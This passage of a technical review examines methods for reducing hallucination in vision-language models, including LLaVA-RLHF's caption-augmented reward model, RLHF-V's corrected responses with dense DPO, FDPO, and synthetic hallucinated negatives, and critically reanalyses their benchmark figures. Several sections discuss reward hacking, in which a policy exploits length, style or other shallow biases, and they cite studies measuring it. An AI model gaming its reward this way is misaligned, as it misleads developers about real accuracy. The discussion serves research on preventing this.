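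The reward model receives the captions $c$ both when it learns from the 10,000 comparisons and when it scores responses during PPO. The policy never receives them, so it can't copy from them, and after training it needs only an image and a prompt.

In another illustration, the captions describe a place called Javier's Tacos that sells Mexican fast food. The policy can't read the sign and guesses "American Fast Food". A reward model given only the image might accept this answer, but one also given the captions can detect the contradiction from the text alone.

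Sun and colleagues also added fixed rules to the reward. A correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question earns 2 points and a wrong one earns nothing, while an incomplete response loses 8 points. The reward also includes a length term, which is the number of tokens divided by 896 and multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the type of question.

| Type of question | Coefficient | Effect of 100 extra tokens |
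|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −1.1 points |
| Detailed description | −40 | −4.5 points |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.3 points |

These amounts are large, since a lead of 4.5 points corresponds to a 99% chance of winning a comparison in the Bradley–Terry model. The length term also applies to true and false sentences alike. In the made-up example above, a 20-token sentence added to a detailed description would lose 0.9 points for its length, so even a true sentence would lower the reward. Unlike captions, which can teach the policy to avoid false statements, the length penalty teaches it to make fewer statements of any kind.

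### A detail that no caption mentions

How much the captions help depends on what people bother to write in them. Take the photograph of a street with a red bicycle against a brick wall, a lamp post on the left and no people. Suppose that all five captions mention the bicycle and the wall, and none mentions anything else. A policy might add any of three sentences:

- "A man waits beside the bicycle." (false)
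- "There is a lamp post on the left." (true)
- "There is a drain cover by the wall." (false)

The captions are good evidence against the man. If a caption writer mentions a person who is in the picture 80% of the time, the probability that all five leave him out is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. Real writers are less independent than this, because they would all miss a man who is hard to see. The captions are very weak evidence about the lamp post. If a writer mentions a lamp post that is in the picture 5% of the time, the probability that all five leave it out is $0.95^5$, or 77%. The same is true of the drain cover, so the captions can't separate the true detail from the false one, and the reward model still has to rely on the image for that.

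The effect of such cases on the policy depends on how the reward model scores details that the captions leave out. If it penalizes them, the policy learns to omit the lamp post, and coverage falls. Otherwise, the policy can go on inventing drain covers. Factual augmentation should therefore work best on false claims about the main contents of a picture and help less with small objects, positions and counts, which captions often omit. Sun and colleagues did not measure coverage, so their results don't show which happened.

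### What each stage contributed

The table shows their comparison of 7-billion-parameter models. MMBench, in the last column, tests general visual ability with 2,974 multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Reward model | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE F1 | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | None | 1.3 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 38.7 |
| Original LLaVA, then plain RLHF | 7B | 1.4 | 85.4 | 78.2 | 40.0 |
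| Better supervised data (LLaVA-SFT+) | None | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-SFT+, then plain RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
| LLaVA-SFT+, then plain RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-SFT+, then factually augmented RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

Supervised data accounts for 0.5 of the 0.8 points gained on MMHal-Bench and for all of the gains on POPE and MMBench. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench. Only the factually augmented version scored higher than LLaVA-SFT+ on MMHal-Bench, and it lost 1.2 points on POPE and 0.7 on MMBench. The loss on MMBench may be specific to small models, since the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 57.5 to 60.1.

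Sun and colleagues introduced the captions together with the bonus for correct answers and report no run with the captions alone, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 1.8 to 2.1 came from the captions. The length penalty may also have contributed.

The LLaVA-Bench gain is also hard to interpret. Between LLaVA-SFT+ and LLaVA-RLHF, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.2 points on conversation, 4.4 on detailed description and 14.5 on complex reasoning. The reward included a bonus for length only on complex reasoning questions, and GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour longer answers. Longer answers can also add unsupported details. In one of the paper's examples, the models were asked where a photograph with a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" sign was taken. LLaVA-SFT+ answered that it was the Houston airport, while LLaVA-RLHF wrote a paragraph that placed it in the baggage claim area of George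 Bush Intercontinental. The reference answer identifies it only as an airport in Houston, and the city has two large airports.

MMHal-Bench scores have a similar problem. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, with 0 to 2 for answers that contain a hallucination and 3 to 6 for answers that don't. Within each range, more informative answers get higher ratings, so the average can rise even if hallucinations are just as common. The detailed results suggest that this happened.

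| Model | Score, 7B | Answers with a hallucination, 7B | Score, 13B | Answers with a hallucination, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 1.55 | 76% | 1.11 | 84% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ | 1.76 | 67% | 2.43 | 55% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 2.05 | 68% | 2.53 | 57% |

At both model sizes, supervised data lowered the share of answers with a hallucination, but RLHF did not. With only 96 questions, the test could have missed a change of a few points from RLHF, but there is no sign of a large one. The scores are also uncertain. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scores 1.55 here and 1.3 in the previous table, although its results on the other benchmarks match. That difference is nearly as large as the gain in score from RLHF.

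In a blind test by Sun and colleagues, evaluators preferred the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF to LLaVA-SFT+ on 35 questions, preferred LLaVA-SFT+ on 20, and rated the two equal on 41. At 13 billion parameters, they preferred LLaVA-RLHF on 49 questions and LLaVA-SFT+ on 11. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that LLaVA-RLHF's answers were more helpful, which is consistent with its score rising without a fall in hallucination.

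The paper's headline figure is a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench "over other baselines". It does not show the calculation, but the closest match is the rise in score from 1.3 to 2.1, or 62%. Most of that rise came from the supervised data. Compared with LLaVA-SFT+, RLHF improved the score by 16% at 7 billion parameters and 4% at 13 billion. The larger LLaVA-RLHF scored 18% higher than InstructBLIP-13B, the best model from another group, which scored 2.14. The smaller one scored slightly lower than InstructBLIP-13B. These percentages are changes in benchmark score, not in hallucination rate. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with a hallucination fell by 8 percentage points in total, or about a tenth.

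Adding only the yes/no questions from VQAv2 to LLaVA's supervised data was cheaper and gave nearly the same MMHal-Bench score, 2.0. But the model's LLaVA-Bench score fell from 81.0 to 30.4, probably because the model had learned to give very short answers.

The fall in F1 on POPE makes the effect of RLHF look worse than it was. Averaged over the three kinds of questions, accuracy was 83.1% before RLHF and 82.9% after it. The share of yes answers fell from 47.1% to 41.8%, which lowers F1 even when accuracy stays the same. RLHF therefore seems to have made the model more reluctant to say that an object is there, without making it better at telling present objects from absent ones.

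Sun and colleagues also tried using their augmented reward model without reinforcement learning. They used it to filter out 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training data and trained a new model on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores improved by less than a point, and the other benchmarks hardly changed. They suggest that the model needs to learn from its own bad responses, which filtering can't provide, but also that their reward model may have been too weak.

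### Human comparisons since 2023

Large sets of human comparisons remained rare after LLaVA-RLHF, partly because other kinds of feedback looked more efficient. Yu and colleagues, for example, reported better results from 1,400 human corrections than LLaVA-RLHF achieved with 10,000 comparisons. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the main exception. It presents a dataset of more than 120,000 ranked pairs covering images, video and safety, which over 50 annotators helped build in two months. Four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the image questions. The annotators scored each answer for faithfulness, helpfulness and ethics, then ranked the answers and gave reasons. Questions that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each on average. If all the answers were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they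 added errors to one.

Zhang and colleagues also used the written reasons to train the reward model, which first writes a critique of a response and then scores the response with the critique as additional input. GPT-4o expanded the annotators' brief reasons into fuller critiques, and the reward model was trained to produce them. On 170 test pairs from their own dataset, the reward model chose the better response 75% of the time without critiques, 85% with its own critiques, and 93% with the human ones. As with the captions in LLaVA-RLHF, text from people who had seen the image made the scores more reliable. The model's own critiques are less dependable because it has to find the hallucination first. On the hallucination part of another benchmark for reward models, the reward model scored 50.5, compared with 67.6 for GPT-4o and 32.8 for Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model ten times its size.

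Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy with DPO instead of PPO. The reward model's only role was to adjust the strength of each pair, through the constant $\beta$ in the DPO loss:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\mathrm{ori}}\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big), \qquad \delta = r(y_w) - r(y_l)$$

$\beta_{\mathrm{ori}}$ is the usual constant, set to 0.1, and $w$ and $k$ control how much and how quickly $\beta$ grows. If the reward model scores the two responses in a pair almost equally, $\beta$ stays near 0.1. If the preferred response scores much higher, $\beta$ can rise to as much as $1 + w$ times that value. Using the reward model only to adjust $\beta$ limits reward hacking, because the policy isn't trained to find high-scoring responses and people have already chosen the better response in each pair.

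The table shows the results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer and much stronger model than the original LLaVA.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| CHAIRi | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| CHAIRs | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-Wild, detailed description | 91.8 | 104.0 |

As with LLaVA-RLHF, the MMHal-Bench score rose but the number of answers containing a hallucination did not change. This time the data was at least twelve times as large and much more carefully annotated, so the size and quality of the 2023 data were probably not the only obstacle. Both datasets also reward helpfulness, which is where both models improved most. CHAIR rates fell slightly while ratings for detailed descriptions rose, which may reflect a small gain in accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues don't report object recall.

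Another experiment tested whether a reward model could replace the annotators. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the reward model ranked them to make pairs for DPO. Training on these pairs gave far worse results than training on the human data. But the responses in the human data came from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human judgment.

Human comparisons of responses to images are still scarce, so *MSRL* (2026) trains its reward model first on text comparisons, which are plentiful, then on tasks where captions replace images, and finally on comparisons with real images.

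Reward hacking also remains a problem. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found reward hacking in up to 48.1% of cases when the reward depended only on the final outcome. The rate was higher among responses whose reward had risen above that of the supervised model, so reinforcement learning had added new failures to any the model already had. Larger models hacked the reward less often, but size alone did not prevent it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that build plausible reasoning on things that are not in the image. One remedy it lists is to check each step with a separate program, such as an object detector, that doesn't depend on the reward model's interpretation of the image.

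## Human correction of individual segments

A comparison gives one label to a whole response, including both its true and false parts, so it doesn't show which words were false. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) points out that hallucinated text is often a small part of an otherwise faithful response. Annotators can give more precise feedback by marking the false segments or replacing them with true ones.

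### Marking false segments

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, introduced M-HalDetect, the first large dataset of image descriptions with labeled segments. InstructBLIP generated four detailed descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators, who had passed a test with at least 85% accuracy, labeled the segments of all 16,000 descriptions. A segment was "accurate" if the image supported it and "inaccurate" if it named an absent object, described something wrongly or drew an implausible conclusion. "Analysis" covered subjective remarks, such as the mood of a street, and "unsure" was a last resort. Unmarked words counted as accurate.

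Annotators did not always agree on where an error began and ended. If only the colour is wrong in "a blue bicycle by the wall", one annotator may mark "blue" and another the whole phrase. Gunjal and colleagues expect such differences to limit the accuracy of any model trained on the labels.

Gunjal and colleagues first used the labels to train reward models. One classified whole sentences as accurate or inaccurate and was right 79% of the time. Another classified segments and was right 84% of the time, but it needed segment boundaries, which are not marked in new responses. The sentence model gave very high scores to analysis, so choosing responses by its score favoured general commentary over description. They therefore made analysis a separate class. They then generated 64 responses to each prompt with InstructBLIP and kept the one with the best score.

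They also trained InstructBLIP directly on the labels with a method called fine-grained DPO (FDPO). M-HalDetect has no preference pairs, so FDPO has a separate loss for each segment $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDPO}} = -\log \sigma(\pm \beta r), \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x, s_{<})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x, s_{<})}$$

Here $s_{<}$ is the part of the response before the segment. The sign is plus for an accurate segment, which training makes more likely, and minus for an inaccurate one, which training makes less likely. Suppose the false segment "A man waits beside it" starts with a loss of 0.693 and its log-probability then falls by 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the FDPO paper, the loss drops to 0.313. FDPO compares a segment's probability only with its own earlier value, so the partition function doesn't cancel and the derivation of DPO doesn't apply.

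Annotators then checked descriptions of 50 new images, using the same labels. The table gives the share of words that were accurate, not counting analysis.

| Method | Accurate words |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 71% |
| FDPO, ignoring analysis | 83% |
| FDPO, treating analysis as inaccurate | 70% |
| Best of 16 responses | 82% |
| Best of 64 responses | 87% |

FDPO did about as well as choosing the best of 16 responses, but needs only one response per prompt. The measure is a share of words, so shorter descriptions do not automatically score better, but vaguer ones can. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the trained model's descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise.

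The third row shows a side effect of lowering a segment's probability without specifying what should replace it. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, followed by the EOS token. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that when training made this sentence less likely, the model kept describing the image after it had run out of accurate things to mention.

The same problem affects false objects. The street in the earlier example has a red bicycle, a lamp post and no people. Suppose that after "A" the model gives "man" a probability of 50% and "woman" and "lamp" 25% each. If FDPO lowers "man" to 20% and the other two words share the difference equally, each rises to 40%. The total probability of a false word falls from 75% to 60%, but the model is more likely to mention a woman who isn't there. Yu and colleagues criticise FDPO for this reason. FDPO's annotations show which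 segments are wrong but not what the right ones would have been.

### Why correct a response in place

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite the hallucinated segments and leave the rest of the response alone. The corrected response becomes the preferred one and the original becomes the rejected one. To explain the advantage, they divide the difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected response into three parts:

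$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the difference that people care about, such as whether a statement is true. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, a feature that is more common in preferred responses but played no part in the judgment. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, the variation in how the same content is worded. The equation is a way to classify differences, and nobody calculates its terms.

Suppose an annotator prefers "A red bicycle stands against a wall on the right" to "This lovely photo shows a bike parked on the left". The true preference is for "right" over "left", and the choice between "bicycle" and "bike" is noise. If preferred responses throughout the dataset also tend to avoid openings like "This lovely photo", that consistent difference is a shallow bias. It can lead to reward hacking, because the model can lower its loss by dropping such openings without becoming more accurate. Noise has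 no consistent direction, so it only increases the amount of data that training needs.

Correcting the second response in place gives "This lovely photo shows a bike parked on the right". The pair now differs in one word, so the preference depends only on that word. Correcting a false position also spares the annotator from judging which of two long responses is better overall. That may be unclear, because long responses often have different strengths and errors.

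Segment correction works best for positions, numbers and colours, because the annotator can always replace the wrong value with the true one. A hallucinated object may have no such replacement. If a response says "A man waits beside the bicycle" and the street is empty, the annotator can delete the sentence or replace it with a different one. Objects were the most common kind of correction in RLHF-V. If annotators often deleted them, preferred responses would tend to be shorter and name fewer objects, which would itself be a shallow bias. Yu and colleagues don't report how often annotators deleted a segment instead of replacing it.

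### Giving corrected tokens more weight

In plain DPO, the log-probability of a response counts every token equally, although a correction may change only a few. Yu and colleagues replace it with a weighted average. They call the method dense direct preference optimization (DDPO), or dense DPO. If $y_u$ stands for the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ for the corrected ones, the score of a response under a model $\pi$ is

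$$S_\pi(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

In the rejected response, $y_c$ stands for the original false tokens. The weight $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and dividing by $N$ keeps the score from depending on the length of the response. $S$ replaces $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for both the policy and the reference model, and the rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

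If a response has 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, equal weighting gives the corrected tokens 4/64 of the total weight, or 6.25%. With $\gamma = 5$, the value used in RLHF-V, $N$ is $60 + 5 \times 4 = 80$, and the corrected tokens have 20/80 of the weight, or 25%.

These shares understate how much plain DPO concentrates on the corrections. Tokens before the first correction drop out of the margin, as the shared first sentence did in the DPO example. In dense DPO, this happens only if $N$ is the same for both responses. If 30 of the 60 unchanged tokens come before the first correction, the corrected tokens have 12% of the remaining weight in plain DPO (4/34) and 40% in dense DPO (20/50). The unchanged tokens after the correction stay in the loss because the words before them differ between the two responses. If the only correction is the last word, $\gamma$ changes only the size of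 the margin.

As $\gamma$ grows, the unchanged tokens matter less, and in the limit they drop out of the loss. Yoon, Song and Park (2025), in *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination*, use essentially this limiting loss, though a GPT model wrote their corrections. Their proof that ignoring the unchanged tokens loses nothing assumes that the two responses differ in reward only in their corrected segments. With this loss alone, the share of LLaVA-1.5's Object HalBench responses containing a hallucination fell from 66.8% to 14.6%. They list LLaVA-1.5 trained with RLHF-V at 44.6%. They did not run ordinary DPO on their own pairs, so the better result could come from their data as easily as from their loss.

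### What RLHF-V achieved

Yu and colleagues collected 1,400 prompts from an existing instruction dataset and from image description requests that GPT-4 wrote. The responses came from Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. Training Muffin on the corrected pairs took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

| Measure | Muffin | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | 50.5% | 12.2% |
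| Object HalBench, hallucinated mentions | 24.5% | 7.5% |
| MHumanEval, responses with an object error | 33.6% | 21.9% |
| MHumanEval, responses with any hallucination | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination | 68.8% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-Bench, conversation | 89.3 | 93.1 |
| LLaVA-Bench, detailed description | 79.7 | 75.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench, complex reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 |

More than half of the MHumanEval responses still contained a hallucination of some kind.

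Yu and colleagues conclude that RLHF-V became more trustworthy without becoming less helpful. But its LLaVA-Bench scores fell for detailed description and complex reasoning, which usually call for the longest answers. Each category has only 30 questions, so the drops could be noise, but they could also mean that the responses became shorter or left more out. None of the benchmarks in the table measures coverage, so the cause is unclear from these results.

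Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2 to counteract errors in its earlier training data. The next table shows the effects of this step and the corrections separately. Each entry is the share of the 146 MHumanEval responses with a given kind of error, and the last column gives the number with any error.

| Training | Object | Position | Number | Any kind | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
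| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% | 109 |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% | 95 |
| VQAv2 and corrections, plain DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% | 84 |
| VQAv2 and corrections, dense DPO | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% | 81 |

RLHF-V hallucinated in 28 fewer responses than Muffin, and VQAv2 accounts for 14 of the 28. VQAv2 mainly reduced errors about numbers, probably because many of its questions ask for a count. All of the improvement on objects came from the corrections, which reduced the number of responses with an object error from 50 to 32.

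Dense weighting made a difference of 2 percentage points, or three of 146 responses. Yu and colleagues present this as an advantage of dense DPO, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Dense and plain DPO did equally well on objects, while dense DPO did better on positions and worse on numbers. Most of the benefit seems to come from the corrected pairs, which is plausible because much of the unchanged text already cancels out in plain DPO.

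Yu and colleagues also stopped cropping training images at random, because a crop can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions or change its position in the image. When they restored cropping, the share of responses with any hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, although object errors fell slightly.

### Corrections compared with rankings

To compare corrections with ordinary preferences, Yu and colleagues trained the same model on 2,200 human comparisons from the LLaVA-RLHF dataset. Training on only 200 corrected responses produced about the same hallucination rate. The rate kept falling as they added corrections up to the full 1,400, so more might have lowered it further.

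The two datasets differ in more than the type of feedback. Annotators corrected Muffin's own responses, while the comparisons used responses from the model behind LLaVA-RLHF. Muffin may not have been prone to the same errors, and the rejected responses may have been unlike anything it would write. The labels on the comparisons were also noisy. A fair test would have annotators rank some of Muffin's responses and correct others.

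The number of examples also doesn't account for the work each one took. At 2.65 corrections per response, 200 responses contain about 530 corrected segments, and for each segment an annotator had to find the error and write something true. But a tenfold difference in the number of examples is large enough that corrections would probably keep some advantage after adjusting for labour.

The corrections helped LLaVA less than Muffin. When Yu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA on them, the number of hallucinations fell by 13.8% and the share of responses with a hallucination by 5.9%, both in relative terms. For Muffin, that share fell by 26%, though part of the drop came from VQAv2. This may mean that people have to correct each new model's responses to get the full benefit. It may also reflect LLaVA's weaker perception, because a model can't learn to report a position it can't perceive.

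### Objects that belong to the scene

Yu and colleagues also tested whether RLHF-V was less prone to over-generalization, their term for inventing objects that are typical of a scene, such as a person in a street. They picked out the COCO images whose captions mention a living room, kitchen, bathroom or street and listed the ten most frequent objects for each scene. They then compared how often a model hallucinated these objects across all test images and in images of that scene. A model that relies on typical associations should hallucinate these objects more often in the scene itself. For example, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated common living-room objects at a rate of 25.2% overall and 41.8% in images of living rooms.

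The table gives averages over the four scenes.

| Model | All images | Matching scene | Difference, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.8% | 31.0% | 9.2 | 1.42 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 18.3% | 23.5% | 5.2 | 1.28 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 21.3% | 26.2% | 5.0 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4V | 5.7% | 10.8% | 5.0 | 1.88 |
| RLHF-V | 3.9% | 5.6% | 1.7 | 1.43 |

RLHF-V's rate rises by the fewest points in a matching scene, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the corrections taught it the boundary between reasonable generalization and over-generalization. But its overall rate is also the lowest, so the same proportional rise adds fewer points. Its 43% rise is proportionally about the same as LLaVA-1.5's and larger than LLaVA-RLHF's or Qwen-VL-Chat's. If training made a model name every object a fifth as often, the rise in points would also shrink to a fifth, even though the model relied on typical scenes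 as much as before.

The test also leaves out Muffin, so it can't show what the training changed. RLHF-V hallucinates common objects much less often than the other open models, both in typical scenes and elsewhere, but the numbers don't show that it is less influenced by what a scene usually contains.

### Cost and mistakes

Correction is slow because an annotator has to check every statement in a response against the image. The 1,400 responses in RLHF-V needed about 3,700 corrections. Many later methods therefore try to do without human annotators. For example, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) train a model to detect false sentences and have a program rewrite them (*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*). Gu, Wang and colleagues derive a reward for each token from how its probability changes when they corrupt the image (*Token Preference Optimization with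 Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*). *P²-DPO* (2026) reports better results than strong baselines that depend on human feedback, at a similar cost and with a similar amount of data.

Human corrections also contain mistakes. If an annotator overlooks a false segment, it appears in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the pair gives little training signal for or against it. Changing a true segment into a false one is worse, because training then pushes the model towards the error, and dense DPO gives the altered tokens five times the weight of the others. Yu and colleagues write that correcting responses greatly improved annotation quality compared with ranking them, but they don't report a rate of agreement between annotators.

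A second check could catch some of these mistakes. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) describes one for released preference pairs that did not come from human correction. Two vision-language models judge whether the preferred response fixes the hallucination, keeps the essential true content and adds no important new error. If both reject the pair, a third model tries to repair the preferred response and a fourth checks the repair. Checking that true content is kept would be particularly useful for human corrections, since it could flag those where the annotator deleted too much. However, the judges can be wrong, and a pair passes even if only one of them approves it.

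### What a correction leaves out

Annotators correct only what the model has already written. If it describes the street as "A red bicycle stands against a wall", they have nothing to correct, even though the description omits the lamp post. If a longer response omits the lamp post and also gets the bicycle's colour wrong, the annotator corrects the colour, and the lamp post is missing from both versions. Such pairs can't teach the model to include what it left out, but deleting invented objects does teach it that a shorter response can be better.

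GPT-4V, the strongest model at the time, named 2.1 times as many objects per response as RLHF-V, with almost the same share of hallucinated mentions on Object HalBench (7.3% compared with 7.5%). Yu and colleagues attribute the extra detail mainly to GPT-4V's higher image resolution and stronger language model. They don't report how many objects Muffin named before training, so it is unclear whether the corrections reduced that number.

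The RLHF-V researchers tried to make their model more detailed by fine-tuning it on 1,200 long image descriptions written by GPT-4V. It then named about 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of MHumanEval responses with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%, and the share with any hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. They concluded that the model had learned to guess at details it couldn't make out, the same explanation Sun and colleagues gave for the café sign. Annotators could avoid part of this problem by adding missing objects to the model's own responses, but only if they knew which objects the model was able to recognise.

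## Building hallucinated responses for the model to reject

A hallucinated negative is a rejected response that a person or program has deliberately made false. Human correction depends on the errors a model happens to make, whereas a developer can create a hallucinated negative from any accurate description and choose the kind of error it contains.

Suppose the preferred description of the street is "A red bicycle stands against a wall. A lamp post stands on the left." The table shows five ways to get a response for the model to reject.

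| What changes | Procedure | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| The text | A program replaces a true phrase with a false one | "A red bicycle stands against a wall. A parking meter stands on the left." |
| The image | The model describes a damaged copy of the photograph | "A red bicycle stands against a wall. A man waits beside it." |
| The context | The model receives a misleading hint, such as "There is a dog in the picture" | "A red bicycle stands against a wall. A dog lies beside it." |
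| The length | The model has to keep writing after it has described everything | "A red bicycle stands against a wall. In addition, two cars stand further up the street." |
| Nothing | The model describes the photograph several times and a judge picks the worst attempt | "Two bicycles stand against a wall." |

### Editing the text

POVID, a method from 2024, uses an accurate description as the preferred response and creates the rejected one by inserting plausible hallucinations into a copy. It also generates rejected responses from distorted images. HALVA replaces correct phrases with hallucinated ones too, but its loss compares only those phrases, penalizing each hallucinated phrase relative to the correct one it replaced. In a description of a street, for example, "parking meter" might replace "lamp post". A KL penalty on each token keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to that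 of the original model.

HA-DPO (2023) constructs the preferred response instead of the rejected one. The rejected response is the model's own description of an image from Visual Genome, a collection of densely annotated photographs. A GPT model uses the annotations to find and correct false claims in the description, and the corrected text becomes the preferred response. Because this text now sounds like GPT rather than the original model, HA-DPO rewrites both responses in the same style.

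Without this step, the policy could reduce the loss by learning the shallow difference in style. Suppose GPT tends to open with "The photograph captures" and the original model with "The image features". With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy could raise the log-probability of the first opening by 5 and lower that of the second by 5. The margin would grow from 0 to 1 and the loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.313, although the policy would be as likely as before to invent a man. The pair's weight in the gradient would also drop from 0.50 to 0.27, so further training on it would do less to correct the actual error.

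*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) compares all three methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The original model hallucinated in 51.3% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 41.3% with HALVA, 39.0% with HA-DPO and 31.6% with POVID. These improvements are small compared with those that later methods report.

### Damaging the image

A model that can't see the picture properly has to fall back on what it expects to be there. Its description of a damaged image should therefore contain the errors that its language model is prone to. POVID and another method, SeVa, damage the image with noise. (Other methods put the damaged image into the training loss itself.)

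Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, remove information more selectively. At each step of writing, a language model gives every earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token influences the next one. Fu and colleagues average these weights over the $h$ attention heads of an early layer to score each visual token $v$:

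$$\mathrm{Score}(v) = \frac{1}{h} \sum_{j=1}^{h} A_j[\text{last}, v]$$

Here $A_j[\text{last}, v]$ is the weight that head $j$ gives to $v$ when it processes the most recent token. The method then keeps only the 500 visual tokens with the lowest scores. LLaVA-1.5 has 576, so the model loses the 76 it relied on most and describes the image from the rest.

They compared this with heavy noise, using 6,000 pairs for each. The preferred descriptions came from ShareGPT4V, a dataset of detailed captions by GPT-4V.

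| Rejected responses | CHAIRs | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.2 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 51.8 |
| From noisy images | 62.8 | 9.2 | 47.5 | 58.7 |
| From low-attention tokens | 48.2 | 6.1 | 32.0 | 57.3 |

Training on the noise pairs made the model hallucinate more, possibly because a description of a very noisy image has little in common with the real photograph. The model can then fit the preference pairs by imitating GPT-4V's detailed captions, without learning which details are false. Fu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but RLHF-V also hallucinated more after fine-tuning on GPT-4V's descriptions. Training on the low-attention pairs raised coverage by 5.5 points and slightly reduced hallucination.

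*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes one object from a photograph and leaves the rest of the scene intact. A detector called GroundingDINO finds the object and a program masks it, repeating until the detector no longer finds it. The model then describes the masked image ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the missing object, the picture counts as a hallucination-inducing image for that model.

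Yang and colleagues build the pairs one sentence at a time. The model writes alternative next sentences for the same opening text, and the detector checks the objects they name. Suppose the mask covers the bicycle and the description begins "The photograph shows a brick wall." The preferred next sentence might be "A lamp post stands on the left", and the rejected one "A bicycle leans against the wall." The rejected sentence would be true of the original photograph, so training has to use the masked version.

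Yang and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. Let $z = 1$ mean that the model claims an object is present and $z = 0$ that it doesn't, with $v$ for the image and $x$ for the text so far. Then

$$\log \frac{p(z=1 \mid x,v)}{p(z=0 \mid x,v)} = \log \frac{p(v \mid z=1,x)}{p(v \mid z=0,x)} + \log \frac{p(z=1 \mid x)}{p(z=0 \mid x)}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the image, and the second is the expectation from language. Training on a masked image can make the claim less likely by lowering either term. The table shows both cases with made-up odds for the bicycle.

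| Model | Expected odds | Odds from masked image | Odds from original image | Claims bicycle, masked | Claims bicycle, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 1 | 67% | 95% |
| Uses the image better | 4 to 1 | 1 to 8 | 5 to 1 | 33% | 95% |
| Expects fewer bicycles | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 1 | 33% | 83% |

Both trained models do equally well on the masked image, but the last one leaves out more bicycles that are really there. A benchmark of masked images doesn't measure this difference.

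HII-DPO started from 8,000 Visual Genome images and reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench responses containing a hallucination from 52.7% to 4.0%, and its AMBER Hal score from 35.5 to 13.5. Yang and colleagues don't report AMBER's Cover score. It's quite possible that coverage fell, because their check, as they describe it, would also accept a vague sentence that names no object as a preferred sentence.

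Yang and colleagues also built a benchmark of about 800 masked images that make several models hallucinate. When asked directly whether the missing object was visible, Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model, wrongly answered yes only 11.5% of the time, but it named the object in 58.0% of its descriptions. After training, the rates were 9.0% and 20.0%. The description rate was bound to start high because of how the images were chosen. Still, even before training, the model usually answered correctly that the object was missing, so most of the improvement came from changes in what it wrote rather than from better recognition that the object was missing.

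### Misleading the model and making it continue

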